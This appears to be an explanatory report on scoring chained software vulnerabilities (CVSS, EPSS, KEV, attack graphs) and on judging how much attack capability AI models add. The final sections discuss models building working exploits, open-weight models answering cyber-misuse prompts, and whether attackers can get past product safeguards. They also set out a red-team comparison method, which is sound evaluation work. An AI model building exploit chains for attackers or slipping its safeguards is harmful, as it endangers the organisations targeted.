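In July 2025, attackers combined two flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software for organisations. Microsoft rates the entry flaw, CVE-2025-49706, at 6.5 (medium) and the second flaw, CVE-2025-49704, at 8.8. The second flaw lets an attacker run code on the server but requires an account, and the entry flaw removes that requirement. Adding the entry flaw's exploitability subscore (3.887) to the second flaw's impact subscore (5.873) gives 9.760, which rounds to a score of 9.8 for the chain.

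Microsoft patched both flaws, but attackers got around the patches using two closely related flaws. Microsoft scored one of these, CVE-2025-53770, at 9.8. Attackers took over servers at hundreds of organisations, including US government agencies.

### Where the combined score fails

Nobody is responsible for producing a chain score. The CVE Program gives identifiers to single flaws, and NVD adds base scores to their records. The CVSS user guides leave the scoring of chains to "the analyst" without specifying who that is. In practice the analyst will usually be whoever found the chain, who may want it to look serious. An official who receives a chain score should therefore ask who calculated it, and ask for the vector of every link.

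The problem is worse when the flaws in a chain are in different vendors' products. A browser maker scores the browser flaw and the operating system's maker scores the kernel flaw, and neither has much reason to publish a score for the two together. They may also use different versions of CVSS. The metrics in v3.1 and v4.0 don't match, so an analyst has to rescore one of the flaws from the technical evidence before combining the two vectors.

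Version 4.0 also requires the analyst to decide where one system ends and the next begins. In a browser chain that reaches the kernel, the analyst could treat the browser as the vulnerable system and the operating system as a subsequent one, or treat the whole computer as a single system. FIRST defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and set of security policies, which could support either choice. The issue doesn't arise in the worked example because all the harm falls on one system.

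Rating attack complexity takes judgement even for a single flaw, and it is harder for a chain. In the Linux exploits described earlier, one flaw reveals the random addresses where the kernel keeps its data, and a second lets the attacker write to them. On its own, the second flaw has high complexity under version 4.0, because the attacker has to get past address randomisation. In the chain, the first flaw provides the way past it. One analyst might therefore rate the complexity as low because the attack succeeds reliably, while another might keep it high because the attacker still has to defeat a defence.

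The choice can move a chain across the line between high and critical. The Chrome for iOS flaw mentioned earlier, a possible sandbox escape, has a score of 8.3. The v3.1 formula gives that score to a remote attack that requires user interaction, has high complexity, changes Scope and has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. With low complexity, the same attack scores 9.6. If the attacker also has an easy, reliable exploit for the renderer, having to compromise the renderer first is little obstacle, so 9.6 is the better score for the chain.

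The combining rule also leaves out the difficulty of the later links. If flaw A had high complexity, A's score would fall from 7.8 to 7.0, but the chain would still score 8.8 because it takes its complexity value from B. An analyst who thinks a chain is as hard as its hardest link would score it 7.5. When the evidence supports both views, it is better to publish both scores with the reasons for each than to choose one without explanation.

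The scale stops at 10, and some flaws score almost that high on their own. In version 3.1, a flaw that gives any remote attacker full control of one company server already scores 9.8. If the attacker then uses three more flaws to take over the company's entire network, the score can rise by at most 0.2. CVSS can't separate such chains, which are the ones an official most needs to compare.

Fixing one flaw in the chain also doesn't change the other's score. If the maintainer fixes B, a remote attacker can no longer use it to reach A, but A keeps its 7.8, just as B would keep its 6.3 if the maintainer fixed A instead. A team that patches in order of score will fix A first, even if B's patch is ready today and A's will take a month. Fixing B alone may not be enough, though, because another flaw could give the attacker the local access that A requires.

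It therefore helps to know which step the most attacks depend on. *Thinking in Graphs* calculates this for a simulated company network by measuring how often each step lies on the shortest routes between other points. The highest-scoring step was logging in as an administrator with a forged certificate. Hardening the certificate system would block more attacks than fixing any one of the entry flaws.

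### Adding points for the path

The path-based formula described earlier comes from the same October 2026 paper:

- Chain score = CVSS score + 2.0 if the path reaches a critical asset + 0.6 for each high-risk step + 0.3 for each medium-risk step

A flaw with a CVSS score of 6.5 that leads to a critical asset through one high-risk step gets 6.5 + 2.0 + 0.6 = 9.1, which moves it from medium to critical.

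Unlike the rule in the user guides, the formula distinguishes a medium-severity flaw that leads nowhere from one that leads to a company's most important systems. But all of its constants are arbitrary. The author chose them by hand and suggests that each organisation adjust them. The thresholds of 7.0 for high and 9.0 for critical come from CVSS, where scores stop at 10, but the formula's scores can go higher.

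The main result depends on those choices. In the simulated network, the formula raised three medium findings to critical, each with a score of 9.1. If the bonus for reaching a critical asset were 1.8 instead of 2.0, all three would score 8.9 and none would be critical. At 2.0, any flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more becomes critical if it leads to a critical asset, even before the formula counts any steps.

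The step weights are also questionable because a longer attack can score higher than a shorter one that starts from an equally severe flaw. Every extra high-risk step adds 0.6, yet each step is another point where the attack may fail or a defender may notice it. One of the promoted findings had a CVSS score of 5.9 and was seven steps from the critical asset. Another had a score of 6.8 and was only two steps away. Both ended at 9.1 because the longer path added more points.

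The highest score in the test was 11.7. The paper describes this as a ranking, not a CVSS score. The formula also doesn't qualify as a CVSS extension, because FIRST requires extensions to stay between 0 and 10. The test used handwritten network data, so it demonstrates the calculation but doesn't show that the resulting order matches the real danger. An organisation could use the formula to decide what to fix first on its own network. It would be a mistake to compare a 9.1 from this formula with a 9.1 from a vendor, or to write a regulation that treats them as the same.

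### How far scorers agree

Scores from the v3.1 formula match the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS fairly closely. NIST's *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* compared the two and found that they differed by 0.13 points on average, and never by more than 0.40. This suggests that most disagreement about scores comes from the choices analysts make before they use the formula, though it doesn't prove that the experts were right.

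Those choices vary a good deal. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen et al., 2026) describes a survey by Wunder and colleagues of 196 professionals who use CVSS. Participants disagreed with each other, and some disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Hellsten and colleagues attribute the inconsistency largely to vague definitions, such as that of Scope.

The chain of A and B scores 8.8 (High) with Scope Unchanged and 9.6 (Critical) with Scope Changed. According to FIRST, Scope changes when a program escapes from a sandbox or breaks into a higher privilege level of the processor. It does not change when a malicious PDF compromises other files on the same computer, if the PDF reader has no security boundary of its own. An analyst has to know the software's design to tell these cases apart, and someone who knows the browser well may not know the kernel.

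Even FIRST's official guide has an error in the v4.0 version of its web server example. The text describes only a loss of confidentiality, but the vector shows high harm to availability and none to confidentiality. A second person should check every vector against the written description before an official relies on the score.

CVSS also agrees poorly with systems such as EPSS, but that is less surprising because EPSS estimates likelihood, not severity. Disagreement between two people using the same version of CVSS is more serious, because whether a rule with a threshold of 9.0 applies would sometimes depend on who did the scoring.

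### Regrading 9,967 cloud findings

Customers can use the environmental metrics in CVSS to adjust a vendor's base score for their own systems. In an example from FIRST, a flaw that lets a remote attacker take full control of a network device scores 9.3 in version 4.0. The score falls to 8.7 if the device is behind a firewall that keeps internet users out, and to 7.7 if the customer also has an intrusion-prevention system that recognises the attack. These adjustments matter for chains too, because an attacker has to reach the first flaw to start the chain.

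*Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026) measures how often local conditions change a rating. An AI agent reviewed 9,967 findings from eight cloud environments in real use that two commercial security products had graded high. Each finding was a resource, such as a server or a firewall setting, that broke one of the products' rules. The grades came from those rules, not from CVSS.

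The agent changed the grade of 75.1% of the findings, lowering 58.5% and raising 16.6%. In one case, a firewall setting allowed connections from any address on a port meant for administrators. The agent found that everything behind the firewall was reachable only from inside the network, and lowered the finding to medium. In another, a service contained an exploitable package, but no copy of the service was running. The agent lowered that finding to medium too. It raised a finding under the same rule to critical in a different environment, where the package was in active use.

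Better rules would not have solved the problem. For 62 of 138 rules, the agent lowered the severity of some findings and raised the severity of others, and for 57 of those 62 it did both within a single environment. About half of the decisions depended on evidence from outside the flagged resource. An analyst scoring a chain faces the same difficulty, because the danger comes from how the components connect.

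Goldberg and Engelberg checked the agent's evidence against the live systems. The check confirmed the deciding fact in 99.4% of the findings it could resolve, or 81.8% if every unchecked finding counts as wrong. It did not cover the severity grades, so the agent could correctly report that a service is switched off and still be wrong to grade it medium.

The 75.1% is therefore not an error rate for the original grades, and certainly not for CVSS. The agent also needed less evidence to lower a grade than to raise one, which probably explains part of the imbalance between lowered and raised grades. Both researchers work for Sola Security, a security company, and had no attack data to show whether the findings the agent upgraded were more dangerous in practice. The study also left out findings that the products had graded medium or low, so it can't show how many of them deserved a higher grade.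 An entry flaw like the one in SharePoint would have received one of those grades.

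## Estimating how likely a chain is to be exploited

After scoring a chain's severity, the scorer has to judge how likely attackers are to use it. For a published flaw, a defender can check EPSS for a forecast and the KEV catalogue for evidence of past attacks. Neither gives a figure for a whole chain or covers flaws that are still secret, as those in a newly built AI chain often are. Multiplying the scores of the individual flaws is usually the wrong way to estimate the chain's likelihood of exploitation.

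### What EPSS predicts

EPSS gives each published CVE a probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. FIRST publishes updated scores daily. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that any observed attempt counts, whether or not it succeeds, and that the score doesn't account for an organisation's defences or the harm an attack would do. According to FIRST's *The EPSS Model*, evidence of attempts comes from honeypots (decoy machines that attract attackers), intrusion sensors on networks and detection software on individual machines.

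The model learns which kinds of flaw attackers target from 12 months of these observations. Its inputs include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS metrics, online mentions and public exploit code (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*).

A flaw under attack today can still have a low EPSS score, because FIRST uses attack records to train the model but not to calculate the daily scores. Security companies supply those records, and daily scores based on them would reveal data the companies sell. FIRST also found that when a model used recent attack records as an input, it rated flaws with no recorded attacks as very unlikely to be exploited, even though sensors miss many attacks. FIRST advises defenders to disregard a flaw's EPSS score once they have evidence that it is being exploited.

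The current version, EPSS v5, went live on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security, whose staff helped create EPSS, tested how well each version ranks exploited flaws above the rest and reported the results in *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0. On data from May 2026, v5 scored 0.633 and the previous version 0.514.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the previous version of EPSS with a policy of fixing every flaw that CVSS rates 7.0 or higher. The CVSS policy covered 74.6% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in the following 30 days, but it required fixing 50.7% of all flaws, and only about 6% of those fixes addressed a flaw under attack. With EPSS, a defender could cover roughly the same share of attacked flaws by fixing 6% of all flaws, and 47% of those fixes would address a flaw under attack.

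FIRST has never set an official threshold for a high score. In its example from October 2023, fixing every flaw with a score of 0.1 or more would have covered 63.2% of the exploited flaws. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would have lowered coverage to around 45%, but a larger share of the fixed flaws would have been exploited ones. Few flaws score as high as 0.1, so an official who reads that score as "probably safe" has misunderstood the scale.

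Outsiders can't inspect the model. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, complained that only a handful of people could see the code and data for an earlier version. FIRST says its commercial partners asked it not to share the data. The scores are public, though, so researchers can compare them with what attackers did later.

### The KEV catalogue and NIST's formula

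CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue if it has a CVE ID, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, such as a patch. CISA counts failed attacks as evidence, but not scanning for the flaw or publishing exploit code.

The KEV catalogue had 1,226 entries when Koscinski and colleagues studied it, while the EPSS team was recording exploitation attempts against about 12,000 flaws every month. An official who hears that a flaw "has been exploited" should ask whether this means that KEV lists it or that the EPSS team has recorded attempts against it. A flaw may have been exploited even if it isn't in KEV, and the date on an entry is when CISA listed the flaw, not when attacks began.

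In 2025, NIST proposed a way to estimate which flaws attackers have probably used already, including those missing from KEV. The metric is called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV), and it combines a flaw's past EPSS scores. Risk Based Prioritization's *Grouped EPSS* explains the principle, which is to calculate the probability that nothing happened in any period and subtract it from 1:

- LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − w₁E₁) × (1 − w₂E₂) × … × (1 − wₙEₙ)

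Each E is the EPSS score at the start of a 30-day period. The weight w is 1 for a full period and smaller for an incomplete last one, so a 15-day period has a weight of 0.5. A flaw that scored 0.05 at the start of 12 consecutive full periods has an LEV of 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

NIST presents the result as a lower bound because EPSS scores tend to be too low for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. But the formula treats the 12 periods as independent, which can make the result too high. Suppose that out of every 20 flaws with a score of 0.05, attackers exploit the same one every month and never exploit the other 19. The probability that a flaw is exploited during the year is then 5%, but the formula gives 46%. The same 12 scores are consistent with any probability from 5% to 60%, depending on how the periods are related.

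### Two tests of the scores

Koscinski and colleagues compared four scoring systems on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly updates from April to July 2024. The systems were CVSS, EPSS, SSVC (a decision tree that recommends an action) and the Exploitability Index, which uses machine learning on flaw descriptions and the product's history of exploitation. Microsoft supplied the CVSS scores, and a security team worked through the SSVC tree for each flaw. The EPSS scores all came from 9 July 2024, when 142 of the flaws had no score yet.

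The four scoring systems hardly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete, was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. CVSS put more than half of the flaws in its three highest bands, while EPSS put only four flaws in its top three.

Measures of severity and likelihood are expected to disagree somewhat, but part of the disagreement comes from the method. The researchers divided the EPSS scale into equal bands, as they did with CVSS, but EPSS scores are probabilities of a rare event, so most are close to zero. A flaw with a score of 0.09 falls in the lowest band even though it ranks above most other flaws.

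Thirteen of the 600 flaws were in KEV. Twelve of them had CVSS scores of 7.0 or higher, but so many of the 600 scored that high that a defender would have had to fix hundreds of flaws to cover those 12. EPSS scored only one of the 13 above 0.7. It scored nine below 0.1 and had no score for the other three.

Koscinski and colleagues separately looked up the monthly EPSS scores of all 1,226 KEV entries from before CISA listed them. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5, and 22.4% had no score. Monthly readings can miss a rise just before listing, and no forecast can help with a flaw that CISA lists on the day it is disclosed. Still, a low EPSS score is not evidence that a flaw is safe.

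A fairer comparison selects the same number of flaws with each system. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed each flaw's CVSS and EPSS scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They took the top 5% of flaws under each system and counted how many CISA added to KEV in the next 180 days. They excluded flaws that were already in KEV on day 30.

| | Published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
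|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the test | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws each system could choose | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Chosen by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Chosen by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Possible range for CVSS | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| Chosen by neither | 21 | 6 |

The range for CVSS is wide because so many flaws have the same score. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws were tied at 9.8 for the last 1,678 places, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places with the flaws published first. Even the luckiest choice among the tied flaws would have given CVSS only nine, so EPSS clearly did better in 2025. In early 2026, either system could have come out ahead, depending on how the tie was broken.

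A random 5% would have caught about two of the 40 flaws in the first group, so both systems were useful. Even together, though, they missed more than half of the flaws in each group. The CVSS result also depended on who assigned the scores. When Martinuz and Ceravolo counted only scores from the NVD itself, CVSS caught one flaw in the 2025 group and none in the 2026 group.

Both groups predate EPSS v5, so the test can't confirm the improvement that its developers report. It also suggests that new flaws are harder to forecast than the developers' overall figures imply. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that 38% of exploitation attempts targeted flaws published more than ten years earlier. A model can do well overall by recognising these older flaws, but that doesn't help someone assess a new chain.

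### Flaws that have no score

EPSS covers only published CVEs, and KEV lists only vulnerabilities that have a CVE ID. A chain that a model has just found usually has neither an EPSS score nor a KEV entry for any of its links. LEV can't score those links either, because it needs past EPSS scores. Most findings on Anthropic's dashboard are probably in this position, because maintainers have not patched them yet and a CVE usually becomes public around the time of the patch.

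The gap can continue after a flaw is public. A supplier can reserve a CVE number and mention it in an advisory before anyone publishes the official record. Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 such numbers on 5 October 2026, some of them for flaws with exploits available. A tool that reads only the official list misses them all. VulnCheck's *Reserved But Exploited CVEs* lists unpublished CVEs with known exploits or evidence of attacks, and is worth checking before recording that a flaw has no history of exploitation.

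If a chain has no score, the scorer should write "not scored" rather than zero and estimate the likelihood of exploitation both before and after disclosure, because it changes when the flaw becomes public. Before disclosure, the likelihood depends on how many people know about the flaw and how easily others could find it. How easily they could find it depends partly on the model the finder used and the tools attackers already have, since a flaw that one model found in an afternoon may not stay secret for long.

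Even a vague announcement about a severe chain can raise the likelihood of an attack, though the evidence here is a single case. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer who knew only roughly what an unpatched flaw was about. The developer's own AI agents used that rough knowledge to find the exploit well before the public patch.

To estimate how likely exploitation is after disclosure, the scorer can look up the first-month EPSS scores of published flaws of the same type, in the same product and with the same access requirements. This gives a rough range for each link but not a figure for the whole chain.

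### Why two scores do not make a chain score

Suppose that a chain has two published flaws with EPSS scores of 0.30 and 0.20. The scores support several different calculations:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will attackers exploit both, if the two events are independent? | 0.30 × 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Will attackers exploit both, with no assumption? | from max(0, 0.30 + 0.20 − 1) to min(0.30, 0.20) | 0 to 0.20 |
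| Will attackers exploit at least one, if the two events are independent? | 1 − 0.70 × 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Will attackers exploit at least one, with no assumption? | from max(0.30, 0.20) to 0.30 + 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.50 |

Two events are independent if knowing that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Attacks on the flaws in a chain are rarely independent. If attackers use the second flaw only after the first, every month with an attack on the second also has an attack on the first. The probability of both is then 0.20, more than three times the 0.06 obtained by multiplying the two flaws' separate probabilities. At the other extreme, attackers might never use both flaws in the same month, and the probability of both would be 0.

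When attackers use two flaws together, the flaws' EPSS scores become linked. In the SharePoint attacks of 2025, attackers used the entry flaw to reach the second one, so a sensor that recorded the whole attack would have recorded attempts on both. In the months of data that EPSS trains on, recorded attempts on the two flaws then rise together. But EPSS publishes a separate score for each flaw, without indicating that the same attack contributed to both.

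Even a correct probability that both flaws will be exploited would not be the probability that they will be exploited as a chain, because EPSS counts attempts anywhere in the world. One group might use the first flaw against hospitals while another uses the second against banks, and both flaws would count as exploited although nobody had used them together. A similar problem arises when two chains share a flaw, as the Ivanti chains did. The shared flaw's score could not be used to tell which chain attackers were using.

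Scores of 0.30 and 0.20 give only an upper limit on the probability that someone uses the chain. Using it requires exploiting both flaws, so if the scores are accurate, the probability that anyone does so this month is at most 0.20. The probability of an attack on one particular organisation is usually lower still. The upper limit can also change, because both scores may be out of date once someone publishes working code for the chain.

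The figure of 0.44 is the easiest to misuse, because FIRST recommends the calculation behind it for a different purpose. FIRST's *What is EPSS?* gives the example of an organisation with 100 flaws, each with a 5% probability of exploitation. If the events are independent, the probability that attackers exploit at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. This calculation is useful for comparing two servers with many separate flaws, but a chain works only if the attacker exploits every link. Adding a third link would raise the "at least one" figure even though the attacker would have more to do.

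In its guide, FIRST advises that defenders can worry less about flaws that are unlikely to be exploited and would do little harm. Other flaws are likely to be exploited but not severe on their own, and FIRST says researchers still need to study how attackers might use these in chains. The entry flaw in a chain is often of this kind.

The evidence may also cover some links in a chain better than others. Network sensors can detect an attack on a web server, but the last step of a browser chain takes place inside the victim's computer. EPSS has included detections from individual machines and malware since its fourth version, which probably reduces this difference in coverage but doesn't eliminate it.

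### Attack graphs

Researchers worked on the probability of multi-step attacks long before EPSS. In the late 1990s they began drawing attack graphs, which map the ways an attacker could move through a network. Each point is something the attacker has gained, such as the ability to run code on the web server, and each connection is an exploit leading from one point to the next. Some versions assign a probability to every exploit.

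When an attacker needs to complete several steps in sequence, the analyst multiplies together the probabilities of each step succeeding, given that the earlier ones have succeeded. When the attacker has alternative routes, the analyst calculates the probability that every route fails and subtracts it from 1.

The second rule fails if the routes share a step. Suppose two routes begin with the same step, which works half the time, and each then has a different second step that works 80% of the time. Each route succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Treating the routes as independent gives 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which is impossible because the attacker gets past the first step only half the time. The correct answer is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.48. Software for large graphs has to track every shared step to avoid this mistake.

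An attack graph also needs a lot of information about the target:

- which machines can connect to which others
- the software on each machine and its known flaws
- what each exploit requires and what it gives the attacker
- which accounts and passwords work on more than one machine
- the probability that each step succeeds once the attacker has reached it

The last item, the probability that an exploit attempt on a given machine will succeed, is the hardest to get. Analysts have often derived it from the CVSS exploitability metrics, but those rank attacks by difficulty and do not measure how often they work. EPSS doesn't supply this probability for the graph either, because a score of 0.30 means there is a 30% chance that someone will attempt an exploit somewhere.

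Hellsten and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used several scoring systems to model how an attack spreads through a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that hackers attacked in 2015. EPSS scores for grid equipment are very low because criminals have trouble making money from attacking it. To get more informative numbers, the researchers assumed that the score stays constant and extended the 30-day forecast to a year with the formula 1 − (1 − EPSS)^(365/30). A 30-day score of 1% becomes 11.5% over a year.

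They call this assumption naive, and it has the same independence problem as LEV. A longer period also doesn't fix the main weakness: a model trained on common attacks has little relevant data when the likely attacker is a foreign state with a particular target. The scoring systems disagreed strongly in this model too, and Hellsten and colleagues conclude that the choice of system could change which flaws a defender fixes first.

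A browser chain needs a much smaller graph, with one machine and three steps in a fixed order. If the evidence file records how often each step worked, the scorer can calculate how reliable the chain is against a machine like the one in the test. The scorer would still have to judge whether anyone will use the chain.

### When retries are cheap

If each of a chain's three steps works 80% of the time once the attacker has reached it, the whole chain works 51.2% of the time (0.8³). This figure understates the likelihood of exploitation if the attacker can retry. With five independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 97% (1 − 0.488⁵).

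An attacker who can keep the progress from earlier steps has even better odds. With up to five tries per step, each step works 99.97% of the time, and the whole chain works 99.9% of the time. A success rate from a test is therefore hard to interpret unless the file also records what happens after a failure.

Retries help when failures come from chance, such as the timing of two events inside the program, but not when they come from a fixed feature of the target. If 51.2% of machines have a setting that always lets the chain through and the rest have one that always blocks it, an attacker who tries a randomly chosen machine five times has a 51.2% chance of success, the same as with one attempt.

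Many real cases are probably in between. Suppose that 64% of machines are unpatched and the chain works on 80% of attempts against them. A single attempt on a random machine again succeeds 51.2% of the time, but five attempts raise this only to 64%, because retries never work on patched machines. The same single-attempt result is therefore consistent with a five-attempt success rate of 51%, 64% or 97%, depending on why the failures happened.

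Attempts can also affect each other. A failed kernel exploit may make the next attempt harder by crashing the machine and alerting its owner, or more likely to work if the attacker learns from the crash and corrects the exploit. AI agents could make such corrections more common if they can easily read the error and rewrite the code, but the calculation can't measure how often they succeed.

Attackers who don't care which organisation they break into can avoid fixed obstacles by changing targets. Five attempts on five unrelated machines have a 97% chance of at least one success, even if retrying on any one machine would be pointless. A scorer should therefore say whether the estimate is for a named organisation or for anyone who runs the software. The estimate for anyone who runs the software is usually more relevant to a regulator.

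### Whether past attacks still predict new ones

EPSS learns from how attackers behaved over the previous year. If AI lets them turn a newly disclosed flaw into an exploit much faster, its predictions could be out of date. Data from 2026 suggest that attackers start quickly when they exploit a flaw, but that they still exploit only a small share of flaws.

*71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security company Rapid7, for the third quarter of 2026. The figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, so it doesn't mean that they exploit 71% of all new flaws within a week. In older data from Cyentia, the halfway point for exploitation was 139 days after publication. The two companies use different data, so attackers may have sped up less than these figures suggest. Counts for recently disclosed flaws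 also overrepresent fast attacks, because the slower ones haven't happened yet.

Martinuz and Ceravolo's test provides a check that uses a single method. In their 2025 group, CISA added 132 flaws to KEV within 210 days of publication, and 70 of them (53%) were in the catalogue by the seventh day. In the early 2026 group, 27 of 44 (61%) were. The difference between the groups could easily be chance, but in both, more than half of the listings came in the first week. The main comparison began on day 30, so it left out most of the flaws that attackers used. The flaws it left out were also the ones that gave defenders the least time.

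Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). Its researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly building exploits for selected high-risk flaws, not to a surge in zero-days. They think attackers may be using AI to compare software before and after a patch. EPSS can at least score these flaws, since they have CVEs, but the scores have to be useful within days.

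The number of disclosed flaws has grown much faster than the number that attackers use. Empirical Security reports that disclosures more than tripled in 2026 and that exploited flaws did not keep pace. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reports that the number of flaws in KEV or with an EPSS score above 10% has stayed largely flat. In *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, Poireault (2026) attributes the 1% figure to VulnCheck and cites one of its researchers, who said AI was so far helping vulnerability research more than exploitation.

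That 1% rate is a poor guide to any particular chain. Many of the flaws it covers are recent, and most have probably never been part of a working exploit. A chain that a model has already run from end to end belongs to a much more dangerous group, and nobody has published a rate for that group.

Calculating a rate from public totals is risky too. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, counted 57,883 new CVEs and 674 new entries across several catalogues of exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026. The site deliberately does not divide one count by the other. More organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the CVE count without any change in attackers' behaviour.

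EPSS could go wrong in two ways as attackers adopt AI. The first concerns exploit code, which EPSS treats as a warning sign. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) says fake exploits written by AI are now common for well-known flaws, and many supposed exploits on GitHub contain no exploit code at all. Published code is therefore a weaker sign of danger now. The absence of published code is also less reassuring, because an attacker with a capable AI model may be able to write an exploit from the patch. Empirical Security says v5 is better at recognising relevant exploit code, but doesn't report how well v5 deals with fakes.

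Attackers used to ignore many medium-severity flaws because chaining them took rare skill, so a model trained on data from that period would rate such flaws as unlikely to be exploited. If AI makes chaining them easy, attackers could start using flaws that EPSS ranks low. There is no good evidence yet that this has happened on a large scale. The weaker EPSS result in early 2026 rests on 11 flaws and a tie-break, so it can't settle the question.

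Regular retraining should correct some of these errors, but only after attackers have changed their behaviour and sensors have recorded it. Empirical Security says the third version lost only a little accuracy over two years, though for most of that time models could not yet build chains on their own.

For a confirmed chain, a scorer should therefore not wait for EPSS to rise. CVE-2025-68613 had a score of only 0.035 a week after its publication in December 2025, although that put it in the top 5% of new flaws. By day 30 its score was 0.638, and CISA added it to KEV in March. A defender had time to react in that case, but when attacks begin in the first week, the working exploit in the evidence file is a better warning than a score based on only a few days of public information.

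## From the severity of the flaws to the danger of the model

A working exploit is good evidence about the software it attacks but weaker evidence about the model that wrote it. The model's danger depends on how much capability it adds beyond other available tools, and a chain's CVSS score doesn't measure that.

A model can find a critical chain without giving attackers any new capability. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used software library. The flaw became public in December 2021 and has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. If someone had tricked a model into finding it at that time, when no other tool could, attackers would have gained a great deal. A model that finds it today doesn't help them, because every scanner already detects it.

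Minor flaws are equally poor evidence that a model is safe. A flaw can do only as much harm as the software allows, so a model that searches an offline image viewer may find no flaw rated above medium severity, even if it is highly skilled. The testers may also have chosen a well-defended program, stopped early, or left on safeguards that made the model refuse. Modest flaws can also combine into a severe chain, as they did in the Linux exploits.

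### Evidence about the model

Officials can learn more about the model from how it got the result and from whether open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can reproduce it.

| Evidence | Suggests more added capability | Suggests less |
|---|---|---|
| Other models | Weaker and open-weight models fail with the same tools and budget | They get the same result |
| Targets | Many kinds of well-defended software | One neglected program |
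| Success rate | Most attempts succeed, on flaws new to the model | One success in an unknown number of attempts |
| Cost | The whole search is cheap, failures included | The search costs more than most attackers can spend |
| Human help | A non-expert gave one general instruction | An expert chose the target and corrected the model |
| Safeguards | An attacker can get the result from the public product | Only a restricted version without safeguards produces it |

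Whether other models can do the same matters most, because an attacker who loses access to one model will switch to another. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and such models also refuse less often. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave a prohibited answer to 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, while every closed frontier model stayed below 16%. These rates only measure how often models comply, and an open model that complies with a request to build a chain may still be unable to build one.

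A model can be much more dangerous in one product than in another. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners. A chain built with Mythos 5 is evidence of what the underlying model can do, but it is evidence of danger from Fable 5 only if an attacker can get past Fable 5's safeguards.

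How much capability a model adds also depends on the attacker. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run code on a remote machine and had a complete working exploit the next morning. An expert would have gained less. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a vulnerability researcher with early access says that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle. The researcher adds that Mythos Preview found more with a weaker prompt, which lowers the barrier for newcomers.

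*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, advises companies to state which attackers they have in mind, from novices to well-resourced groups, and what skills and tools an attack requires. Officials should ask for the same information with any claim about how much capability a model adds.

Cost figures are useful only if they include failed runs. Carlini and colleagues say the run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000, though it also produced several dozen other findings. An attacker who needed a flaw that serious would have had to budget for the whole search.

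### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison changes the model and keeps everything else the same. A tester could proceed as follows:

1. Choose flaws that none of the models could have seen in training.
2. Give every model the same software, instructions, tools and starting access.
3. Include the best open-weight model, the developer's previous model and the best conventional tools.
4. Test with safeguards off to measure ability, then with safeguards on to measure what a customer could get.
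5. Run each model many times, and record the failures, the cost and any human help.
6. Have the results graded by someone who doesn't know which model produced them.

A weaker model can easily look as capable as a stronger one if testers show it where the flaw is. Suppose that one of a program's 1,000 files contains a serious flaw, and that a weak model recognises it 90% of the time when given that file alone. If the model also reports flaws in 30% of the harmless files, searching the whole program produces about 300 false alarms and at most one real finding. An attacker would need an expert to sort through the reports.

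A tester comparing two models should make the weaker one search for the flaw if the stronger one had to. Alternatively, the tester can give both models the flaw's location and claim only to have compared how well they exploit it. An official should ask which method a developer used, for example when Anthropic reports that weaker models identified the same flaws as Fable 5 in the case behind the June 2026 order.

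A model may have read about known flaws in training, so Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that became public after the training cutoff. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model produced its first working demonstration against the Windows kernel within 31 minutes. The test measures how fast a model can turn a patch into an exploit, which matters for N-days, but not whether the model could have found the flaws itself.

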